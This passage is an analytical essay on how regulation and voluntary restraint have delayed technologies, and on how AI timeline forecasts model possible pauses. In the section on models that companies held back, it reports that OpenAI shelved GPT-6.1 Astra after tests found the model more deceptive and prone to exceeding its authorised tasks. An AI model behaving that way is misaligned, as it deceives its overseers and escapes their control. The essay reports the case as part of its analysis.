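| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Privacy regulators' objections to training on users' posts |
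| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Announced June 2026 | No date given in June 2026 | Open | Digital Markets Act |

These lags are not all legal delays. Google told Ireland's privacy regulator in June 2023 that it was about to launch Bard in the EU, then postponed the launch for about a month because the regulator wanted more information. Google may have spent the other three months of the lag on legal preparation, or may have wanted to start with fewer countries. In June 2024 the same regulator asked Meta to pause its training plans, so the request can explain at most nine of the 18 months Europeans waited for Meta AI.

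Apple provides a better test. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology platforms to open up to competitors. It covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac from October 2024 if they set it to American English, but had to wait until the following spring to use it on an iPhone. The software was much the same, so the law, or Apple's response to it, probably caused the wait. But Apple added French, German, Italian and Spanish only that spring, so Europeans who wanted to use it in those languages lost little or no time because of the law.

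The dispute over Siri AI, a new version of Apple's voice assistant, shows how hard it can be to tell who caused a delay. Apple says that EU regulators rejected every proposal it made for bringing Siri AI to iPhones and iPads (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). The EU blames Apple (ABC News, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). Both accounts may be biased, since Apple benefits if the law looks burdensome and the EU benefits if compliance looks easy. Chinese users also have to wait (Chen, 2026, *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*), so European law is not the only thing holding up the product.

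Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) describes a study which found that companies had delayed or blocked 11 percent of advanced language model releases in Europe compared with the United States. The other 89 percent, which a list of late launches would leave out, presumably arrived at about the same time. The study attributes the delays to data protection rules, but a late release doesn't by itself show that a rule caused it.

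Companies blamed the delays in the table on privacy and competition laws. The EU AI Act's first duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, after all the completed launches in the table. Those launches are therefore weak evidence of what the Act will do.

European rules can also restrict who builds with a model. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its new image-and-text models in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. The licence for the first of them, Llama 3.2, barred companies based in the EU from building with it, but let Europeans use products that others had built with it. A European developer could therefore lose business to an American one while European customers noticed little difference.

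In all these cases, the companies had already built the technology and released it elsewhere. The rules delayed its release in Europe but did not change when AI first reached that level of ability.

### Models that companies held back themselves

In 2026 two American companies held back powerful models because of their own safety concerns. To a customer, this could look like the effect of regulation, but no law required either company to wait.

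Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. In April, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, it restricted access to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. On 9 June the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

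The restriction delayed general access to a model of this class by at most about two months. The delay may have been shorter, because Anthropic might have needed some of that time to prepare a commercial launch anyway. It continued past June for users whose requests went to the weaker model. The public also got a model with safeguards instead of the one that selected organisations had been using.

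Restricting the release of Mythos did not delay its ability to exploit software flaws, because Anthropic already had the model. In a June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI found that this ability was about seven months ahead of the trend. A forecaster who counted only models on general release would have missed that jump in April.

OpenAI went further by giving up a model altogether. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

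If the milestone is the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the delay has no end date. If it is OpenAI's next flagship model, the delay was about two to seven weeks, depending on when in October the release would have happened. Customers could still buy a leading model from a competitor in the meantime, so the effect on the whole market was probably smaller.

The effect on ability is harder to judge than in Anthropic's case. OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra, so shelving it did not delay that model's abilities. But fixing its faults may have diverted staff and computing power from the next model, which would delay later progress. The work may also have made the next model more useful, since customers can't safely give long tasks to a model that exceeds its instructions. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said its stricter safety requirements were slowing its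 releases. Such requirements can leave a company free to keep building stronger models that the public can't yet use, unlike proposals to slow AI development itself.

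## Collections of many technologies, and the problem of selection

Each history so far covers one technology or a group of similar products. A forecaster needs answers to more general questions, such as how often people have held back a valuable technology and what made the restraint last. A few researchers have looked for answers by collecting cases, but they disagree, partly because they chose different cases.

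### Technologies that people had reason to build

The most deliberate collection is the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* from AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop. It covers cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it, because of harms that would mostly fall on others. A product that a company dropped because it didn't work would not count. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work.

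They have investigated three cases. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what people gave up in each.

| Case | Estimated value forgone | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Nobody knows yet whether it would work safely |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | American orders collapsed when demand for electricity fell short |
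| Human challenge trials, for covid-19 | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | The trials would probably have saved only weeks |

The same page lists 11 plausible cases that the group had not investigated, including airships, human genetic engineering and the use of nuclear explosives in construction.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that whether anyone pursues a technology depends strongly on social attitudes, both to the technology and to breaking the rules on it. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator would risk a fine, and doctors might also refuse to work with it again. Scientists seem to have the most influence while a technology is new. Regulators also have a reason to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for rejecting something useful.

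Some of the post's evidence is weaker than it looks. The post says safety oversight made American reactors ten times as expensive to build, but their cost rose far less than that up to the mid-1970s, and regulation caused only part of the rise. The biggest uncertainty the post acknowledges is who would have received the benefits. Cleaner air is worth a great deal to the public, but a utility can't charge for it. If nobody could have collected most of the value, there wasn't much temptation to resist.

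### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means changing the planet's environment on a large scale to counteract climate change. AI Impacts studied the most discussed method, stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or another material high in the atmosphere, where it would form a thin haze and reflect some sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth in the same way.

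This could be called a temptation because it looks very cheap. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the estimated benefit to the world. But a single large country would gain only about $10 billion a year more from it than from its existing climate policies. A coastal city could build flood defences for the same money or less, and an oil company would roughly break even.

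The benefits are also uncertain. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) reports that climate models consistently show the method could start to cool the planet within months. Their rainfall projections differ, in some regions even on whether rainfall would rise or fall.

Scientists first published papers on reflecting sunlight in the 1960s, but for decades most treated the subject as taboo. They feared that governments would use it as an excuse not to cut emissions. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prize-winning atmospheric chemist, published an article that took the idea seriously. The number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009.

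Outdoor experiments were much harder to carry out. AI Impacts wrote in March 2023 that researchers had attempted two since 2010 and completed neither, and it blamed sceptical climate scientists and environmental campaigners. The causes were more mixed than that. In 2012 a British team planned to spray water from a hose hanging from a balloon. Campaigners opposed the test, but according to SRM360, a website on sunlight reflection, the team cancelled it because two of the researchers held a related patent.

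Opposition clearly did affect the other experiment, Harvard University's SCoPEx. The team planned a balloon flight from northern Sweden in June 2021 to test whether the balloon could later carry equipment for releasing particles. It called off the flight after its advisory committee recommended consulting the Swedish public first, including Indigenous people. Harvard announced in *An Update on SCoPEx* (Shaw and Stock) that the lead scientist had given up the experiment, but didn't say why. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes the lack of field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents.

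AI Impacts also missed a test. *Researchers launched a solar geoengineering test flight in the UK last fall* (Temple, 2023) revealed that British researchers had released a few hundred grams of sulphur dioxide from a weather balloon in September 2022. The same year an American start-up, Make Sunsets, launched balloons from Mexico without permission. The Mexican government then announced a ban and the company moved its flights to the United States, according to *Geoengineering the stratosphere* by Geoengineering Monitor, which campaigns against the technology. This is one of the few points where law mattered, as the main obstacles elsewhere were a lack of funding and the fear of controversy.

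The restraint has since weakened. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £56.8 million on the subject. *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026) reports that the agency chose 21 projects in May 2025. ARIA says only one team, which thickens sea ice in Canada, has used the money to run an outdoor experiment. A test planned for 2026 to 2028 will expose mineral dust to the stratosphere inside a box, then bring it back. The start-up Stardust has raised $75 million in private money and hopes to sell to governments (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*).

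Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* gives a rough idea of how long the taboo may have delayed research on the method. It divides the research needed before any deliberate cooling into three phases, which would take 10 to 22 years if they ran one after another. At that pace, a programme begun in 2006 would have finished between 2016 and 2028, so the results may already be ten years late, or not yet late at all. There is no evidence yet that the taboo delayed use of the method, because no government is known to have wanted to use it and been stopped.

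### Whether one industry can stop while others advance

In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger, who did the three case studies, argues that heavy regulation can stop one industry while the rest of society carries on. He is responding to several writers who had argued that a long halt to AI would need a worldwide police state, or that society would decline without AI. American reactor building, for example, largely ended for decades after 1978 without the catastrophe that someone at the time might have thought necessary, and the economy kept growing.

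Heninger argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, which need skilled people, investors and reliable laws. If regulation breaks up such a cluster, another seldom forms elsewhere, so the work usually doesn't move abroad. Other countries can copy a finished technology much more easily than invent one, so rules are better at preventing an invention than at stopping its spread. Heninger points out that two recent Chinese reactors, both described as new designs, are based on American and German experiments from the 1960s.

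Heninger concedes that most technologies never face a ban, and that bans on frightening ones work only sometimes, after a concerted effort. The Soviet Union, for example, signed a treaty against biological weapons but kept developing them. Heninger also acknowledges that most of the evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, so it can't show that a much longer pause would hold.

Readers on the forum LessWrong raised other problems in replies to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. One noted that Heninger's list leaves out bans that failed, and suggested that these mostly covered things people could make cheaply and in secret. Another doubted that nuclear power is a good guide to AI, because a company can train and sell an AI system within a year, so governments see the economic benefits much sooner. A third argued that historical cases can't account for unprecedented changes such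 as cheap surveillance drones. Such drones would make bans easier to enforce, but would also make past bans a poor guide to future ones.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than nuclear energy regulation. Governments cooperate on arms control but have not stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. Erdil and Besiroglu think the economic and military rewards of AI would give countries similar reasons to defect from agreements to restrict it. They use the Industrial Revolution as a precedent with comparable economic rewards.

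### Britain's bans on exporting machines and workers

In the late eighteenth century Britain led the world in textile machinery and tried to keep its advantage. An act of 1718 had already restricted the emigration of skilled workers. Between 1774 and 1786 Parliament banned the export of many textile and metalworking tools, and of equipment for making paper, glass and pottery.

In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) used government records to study how officials enforced these laws from 1780 to 1843. He found that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity. One emigrant, Samuel Mearbeck, recalled that American customs officers asked how he had left England with his cutlery tools without swearing a false oath, and laughed at his answer. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's study, adds that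 smugglers loaded heavy machines at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery.

Many British manufacturers opposed the bans too. According to *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, from Grace's Guide, they wanted foreign customers and feared that the bans would encourage other countries to develop their own machines. Parliament let skilled workers leave freely from 1824 and ended the controls on machinery in 1843.

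Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that Britain failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its technology. The smuggling shows that people evaded the bans, but it doesn't show how much sooner the machines would have spread without them. Samuel Slater, who had learned cotton spinning in an English mill, emigrated in 1789 and had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island the next year. That was almost 20 years after Richard Arkwright opened the first such mill in England. The bans may have caused some of the lag, but America also had little capital and few skilled mechanics.

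The case does not contradict Heninger's main claim either. Britain was trying to stop other countries from copying machines that its own factories used every day, and Heninger also considers that kind of restriction difficult.

### The Red Flag Acts

Britain's Red Flag Acts, often said to have held back the motor car, were written with heavy steam engines in mind. An act of 1865 required a man with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, and set speed limits of four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878, although someone still had to walk in front. Karl Benz did not patent his car in Germany until 1886. In November 1896 Parliament exempted light vehicles and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour.

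The acts could therefore have delayed the use of Benz's kind of car in Britain by at most about ten years. A more likely limit is five or six years, because French companies began regular sales only around 1891. The United States had no such national law, yet the Duryea company, the first there to build a series of identical cars, did not make its first 13 until 1896. By 1913 Britain was producing more cars than Germany, though fewer than France.

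Without the Red Flag Acts, British engineers might have developed light steam cars in the 1860s and 1870s, long before Benz, since a speed limit of four miles an hour gave them little reason to build anything fast. However, steam coaches had carried paying passengers on British roads in the 1830s and had nearly vanished by the middle of the century, well before the first of the acts. The coaches broke down often, their operators paid heavy road tolls, and they lost passengers to the railways. The tolls were partly a matter of law, so earlier regulation may have done more harm than the Red Flag Acts did.

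### How the choice of cases misleads

People remember some technologies because somebody stopped them. Suppose that campaigners try to stop 1,000 technologies and succeed with 50. Historians write about 40 of the successes, because they make good stories, and about 20 of the 950 failures. A researcher who collects these histories will find that campaigners succeeded in 40 of 60 cases, or two-thirds, although they succeeded in only 5 percent of all their attempts.

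AI Impacts can't estimate a success rate because its definition includes only technologies that people held back from. This also makes it hard to learn why they held back. To show that social attitudes stop technologies, a researcher needs to know how often technologies went ahead despite strong disapproval, as with IVF, or GM crops in the United States.

Another bias hides some of regulation's effects, because technologies abandoned early leave few records and those never started leave none. Histories of software, for example, are unlikely to mention the finished apps that German developers shelved because of Europe's privacy law. This bias makes regulation look less powerful, while the fame of stopped technologies makes it look more powerful, so the overall error could go either way.

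People may also blame strict rules for a decline that began before them. A declining industry has fewer customers and employees to defend it, so such rules may meet little resistance. American utilities had nearly stopped applying to build reactors before the Three Mile Island accident led to many new requirements. British steam coaches had mostly disappeared before Parliament limited their speed.

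Technologies also stall without regulation. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) examined 11 series of performance data by eye and found 18 plateaus, many lasting decades. The periods of progress lasted 20 years on average. The series are not a random sample, but they suggest that a long halt under strict rules is only weak evidence that the rules caused it.

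A better collection would start from a complete list that someone drew up before knowing the results. Rogers came close by studying types of medical device that the FDA had moved to a less strictly regulated class, whether or not inventors then worked on them.

### Features that may predict a lasting delay

Writers on these cases have suggested several features that make a technology easier to hold back for a long time.

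| Feature | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | How broad the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, fixed sites | Inspectors can easily find a reactor, while smugglers could hide a spinning machine | Europe kept out most GM crops, though seed is easy to move | A handful of cases |
| Few builders | Only a few teams planned stratospheric experiments | Few companies could build robotaxis, but Waymo kept expanding | A handful of cases |
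| Available substitutes | Utilities could burn coal instead of building reactors | Opponents blocked geoengineering tests, though little else could cool the planet quickly | Reactors worldwide, but one technology |
| A visible accident | Democracies added fewer reactors after Chernobyl | Robotaxis spread after two serious accidents | 34 countries, but one accident |
| Need for a public licence | Patents and applications rose when the FDA loosened its rules for some devices | Waymo opened in San Francisco before Austin, where it needed no special permit | Dozens of device types and hundreds of approvals |

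The need for a licence is the only factor supported by evidence from many separate products. But the studies of medical devices show only that licensing slows or discourages work, not that it can delay a valuable technology for decades.

Csereklyei and colleagues found that reactors were built faster when oil was expensive. This is the broadest evidence on substitutes, but the link might not hold for a drug or a computer program.

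Nuclear power is the main example of a long slowdown, but it had all five features at once, so we can't tell from it which of them mattered or whether any one would have been enough. Large sites seem the most plausible of the untested features, because a government can't enforce a rule against something it can't find. AI Impacts makes the same point about AI, but adds that a data centre training a powerful model may look much like one updating a search engine, so inspectors could find the building and still not know what it was being used for.

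## How AI timeline models treat regulation

Forecasters have to quantify past delays before they can use them in an AI timeline model. Such a model gives a probability distribution over when AI will reach a milestone, such as being able to do a researcher's job or making the economy grow much faster. Most of the inputs are technical, such as how much computing power companies will have and how quickly they will find better methods. Regulation could affect several of these inputs or none, depending on the rule and the milestone.

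### Four ways to include it

Forecasters can leave regulation out and extrapolate technical trends. The trends of the past few years already include the effect of whatever rules were in force, so extrapolating them means assuming that future rules will slow progress about as much as past ones did, rather than assuming there will be no rules.

A forecaster may instead give a date "barring a slowdown". This avoids having to predict politics, but anyone who wants to know when the technology will arrive must still do so. The condition can also make the forecast hard to check, because if the date passes without the technology, the forecaster may be able to point to some new rule and say it caused a slowdown.

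A forecaster can also assign a separate probability to regulation derailing the technology before a certain year. This accounts for politics, but it assumes regulation either derails the technology or has no effect, whereas many past delays lasted months or years and then ended. Finally, a forecaster can lower one of the model's growth rates. This suits a rule that makes every step more expensive, as reactor safety rules did, but someone has to choose the percentage, which nobody has measured for AI.

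### Two forecasts from 2023

Erdil and Besiroglu asked whether AI that can replace most human labour would cause "explosive growth", meaning a year in which world output is more than 30 percent above its previous peak. They gave this about an even chance of happening by the end of the century. Regulation was one of nine objections they considered, and they judged it unlikely to block explosive growth.

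Erdil and Besiroglu describe three kinds of rule that could slow AI's economic impact. Governments could restrict the largest training runs, ban AI from certain work (in hospitals without human supervision, for example), or use intellectual property law to keep data from developers. Restrictions on training should be enforceable for some time, because the largest runs need so much equipment, but enforcement would get harder as researchers find methods that need less computing power for the same result. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates of how quickly this happened in image recognition, where the computing power needed halved every 9 months by one estimate and every 16 months by the other.

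Suppose a government caps the size of training runs, and some milestone currently needs 100 times as much computing power as the cap allows. If the power needed halves every *h* months, the milestone comes within the cap after

$$h \times \log_2 100 \approx 6.6h$$

months, which is about five years at the faster rate and nearly nine at the slower one. The cap could therefore hold for years, but not indefinitely unless the government kept lowering it. It might hold for longer than this if researchers need large runs to discover better methods.

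A delay of that length would barely affect Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast, because it covers the rest of the century. They accept that regulation may delay AI's economic impact, but doubt that it could do so for several decades. Their judgement doesn't imply that regulation will make little difference over the next five years.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, lists ten things that would all have to happen for AI to transform the economy by 2043. It estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results. It gives a 70 percent chance that regulation will not derail the technology, and an overall probability of 0.4 percent.

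"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gives a 30 percent chance that regulation derails AI. Removing that risk would raise its forecast only from about 0.4 to 0.6 percent, because the five technical and industrial steps, such as cheap robots and enough chips, already multiply to about 1 percent. The 2043 cutoff also gives odd results for shorter delays. A three-year delay would count as derailment if AI would otherwise have arrived in 2041, but would make no difference if the original date were 2035.

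### Forecasting without a slowdown

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, uses a conditional forecast. Its model estimates how much "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better methods) companies need to build AI that can replace their programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three ways to estimate this, none of which uses a measure of regulation: from the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from revenue.

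In its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group predicted in November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

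Three months earlier, the group's most optimistic forecaster had given the AI researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was a report in which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In August, even their fastest forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speedup by November.

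Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The methods in the November update give dates for the superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028, so a wait of a few months would be small compared with the technical uncertainty.

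Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe. A conditional forecast suits this purpose, since a government deciding whether to act needs to know what would happen if it didn't. But someone planning a career or an investment needs an overall probability that accounts for the chance that governments act.

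### A worked forecast

METR measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. METR estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours. Suppose the milestone is six more doublings, which would make the time horizon 64 times as long, or about ten months of full-time work. At the current rate, those doublings would take 6 × 3.6 = 21.6 months.

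| Assumption | Months to six doublings | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 21.6 | none |
| All progress stops once, for 90 days | 24.6 | 3.0 |
| Growth is 30 percent slower throughout | 30.9 | 9.3 |
| Growth is 30 percent slower from month 18 | 23.1 | 1.5 |
| A rule restricts only how people use AI | 21.6 | none |

The 30 percent figure is invented, but the table shows that a rule's effect depends heavily on when it starts. If a rule takes 18 months to come into force, it can slow only the remaining 3.6 months of progress. An 18-month wait is not unusually long. Amodei (2026) notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act. The American rule for small drones took nine and a half years.

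The last row covers a rule such as a ban on unsupervised AI in hospitals. AI would become capable of the work on the same date as without the rule, but its effect on medicine might come years later. If such rules were common, they could eventually slow the technology as well, because AI companies would earn less to spend on computing power.

The doubling time is uncertain. In January 2026, METR (2026) changed its set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over six doublings, that brings the milestone forward by 120 days, more than a 90-day stop would delay it. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster also moved the median date for replacing human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

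A possible pause is harder to summarise than a certain one because it can affect the mean and the median differently. A 40 percent chance that governments stop all progress for a year adds 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 months to the mean. If the forecaster was otherwise certain of 21.6 months, the median stays at 21.6, because there is still a 60 percent chance of no pause. If the chance of a pause were 60 percent, the median would rise by the full 12 months.

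Real forecasts cover a range of dates, so the median moves more smoothly. The next table gives the results in months, assuming every date in the range is equally likely.

| Forecast without a pause | Mean, 40% chance of a pause | Median, 40% chance | Mean, 60% chance | Median, 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 21.6 | 26.4 | 21.6 | 28.8 | 33.6 |
| 18 to 25.2 | 26.4 | 24.0 | 28.8 | 31.2 |
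| 9.6 to 33.6 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 28.8 | 28.8 |

When a confident forecaster gives only a median, readers may not see that the forecast includes a considerable chance of a long pause. Two forecasters who agree on the technology could also give medians seven months apart because one thinks a pause is slightly more likely than not and the other thinks it is slightly less likely.

Forecasts are often clearer when they give the probability of arrival by a certain date. If the 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that outperforms top experts before 2028 also assumes no slowdown, a 40 percent chance of a pause long enough to push the milestone past that date would lower the overall chance to between 21 and 39 percent.

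This calculation assumes that a pause is equally likely whether AI progresses quickly or slowly. But governments may be more likely to act if AI is advancing fast or has just caused an accident, much as nuclear regulators imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island. If so, early dates need a larger correction than late ones. Suppose that, without a pause, AI is equally likely to arrive in 12 months or 36. With a 30 percent chance of a one-year pause in either case, there is a 35 percent chance that it arrives within 12 months. If governments instead pause only in the fast case, with a probability of 60 percent, the chance of arrival within 12 months falls to 20 percent, although the mean arrival time stays the same.

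### What the 2026 proposals would change

In 2026 AI companies and their employees began to call for slower development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models, though "progress will still seem fast". In November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and measures to pace the most advanced AI. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

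Pre-sale testing and the proposed speed limit belong in different parts of a timeline model. If a company has to test a finished AI model before selling it, the test delays public release but not the ability itself, as when companies held back finished models earlier in the year. The speed limit would affect ability more directly. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026), Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and Amodei said this could grow (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)).

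A wait before researchers can use a new model would slow progress less than a complete stop of the same length, because they could keep using the older model. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months, and each one makes research 10 percent faster than the last. With a 90-day wait, researchers would use the older model for about three months out of every four. Their average pace would fall by about 7 percent, and six doublings would take 23.2 months instead of 21.6. A 14-day wait would add about a week.

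The wait matters much more if each model is a bigger improvement. If each made research 50 percent faster, a 90-day wait would cut the average pace by a quarter, and six doublings would take almost 29 months. Both figures ignore the delay that accumulates because each generation helps produce the next. A wait like this would therefore do little while AI contributes modestly to research and would do the most if self-improvement took off, which seems to be what Amodei intends.

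Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the delay was not a response to any particular incident. One company's delay is a weak guide to the whole field, because if a competitor is a month behind, a six-week delay at Anthropic delays the world's first model of that strength by at most a month.

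Amodei would also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a related proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

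A wait of fixed length is a poor model of these proposals. If it takes *a* months to build the AI for each step and *s* months to develop the safeguards for it, and the work on both starts together, the total time is

$$T = \sum_i \max(a_i, s_i)$$

Suppose there are three steps, each with six months of technical work, and the safeguards take four, six and twelve months. The limits add nothing to the first two steps and six months to the third, so the total rises from 18 months to 24. The delay therefore depends on the speed of safety research, which a forecaster would also need to model. If AI speeds up safety research as much as other research, the limits may add very little delay.

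The effect of limits also depends on where they begin. OpenAI's proposal concerns AI that is already more capable than people, so it might not delay a milestone such as matching the best human researchers. Companies would have to agree on how to measure ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). A limit based on perplexity would work only to the extent that perplexity tracks the abilities that worry governments.

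In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would make a later slowdown more feasible, so in a timeline model the proposal raises the probability of a pause, and perhaps how long one could last, but does not directly add months to the forecast.

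None of these proposals is law. Someone building a model today would have to estimate how likely each is to become law, when it would take effect and whether other countries would follow. The companies also have an interest in the outcome, since a rule that slows everyone equally protects whoever is ahead. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own benefit.

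### The case for expecting similar delays

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from getting people to adopt them. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, since they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise production. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, partly because of regulation.

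Many of the delays in earlier cases fit this account. European doctors had new heart stents months before American doctors did, and robotaxis still can't operate commercially in several large American cities. AI doesn't remove the requirements behind such delays. If a company uses a new language model to build a high-risk medical device, it still needs approval from the FDA, which has been slowest with new kinds of products.

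Their argument is weaker for jobs that need no licence. According to Amodei, AI was writing most of the leading AI companies' code by June 2026, though four years earlier it could hardly write a sensible line. These companies develop the models themselves and need nobody's approval to use them for research, which is the use that matters most for the AI Futures Project's forecasts. AI could spread slowly in hospitals and courts for decades without delaying the development of a superhuman AI researcher.

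*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, gives a reason why governments might want slow adoption. It models a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be very harmful, with society learning about the danger over time. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually at first and then faster. If the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly, because there is more to lose from adopting it before the risks are clear.

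This model is about what governments should do, so it is useful in a forecast only if they are likely to do it. In the model, companies adopt the technology in a way that is not best for society when they don't pay for all the damage they cause. A uniform rule helps but is generally not enough, because the risks differ between industries. Even if governments followed the advice perfectly, they would delay AI's economic effects more than its abilities.

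### The case against

Software is much easier to copy than a reactor or a robotaxi service. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a company can train an AI system once and then run copies of it throughout the economy. A rule may delay the first copy, but later copies don't face the same technical delay.

Copying also makes it easier to move a model to another country, since no researchers have to move with it. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe and might steal the model itself. A thief would still need enough computers to run the model, and those are harder to hide than a copied model.

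Rivalry between states gives governments a reason to avoid delays. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. If only the United States slowed down, it could delay the first advanced AI system by at most its lead over the next country, unless that country relied on copying American work. Military or commercial rivalry also drove nuclear power and GM crops, but no government feared that planting Golden Rice late would lead to military defeat.

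In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) is more hopeful about restraint. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that countries have made extraordinary efforts before when there was enough political will. Advanced AI currently needs large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. Governments could control these chips, just as they can control the large sites that reactors need.

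Algorithms are harder to control than computing power, because research on them is harder to monitor. As algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes the restrictions becomes more dangerous. Carlsmith thinks this could significantly limit how long restraint lasts, especially between countries that don't trust each other. Stopping progress would be easier than deciding when it could safely resume. An international body that approved new systems might need to see secret algorithms that its members would be reluctant to share.

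The largest difference from earlier technologies is that AI speeds up its own research. Gene splicing did not help biologists invent new splicing methods at anything like this rate, and nuclear reactors did not design better reactors. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year on a simple extrapolation, if the acceleration METR found continues to compound. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.

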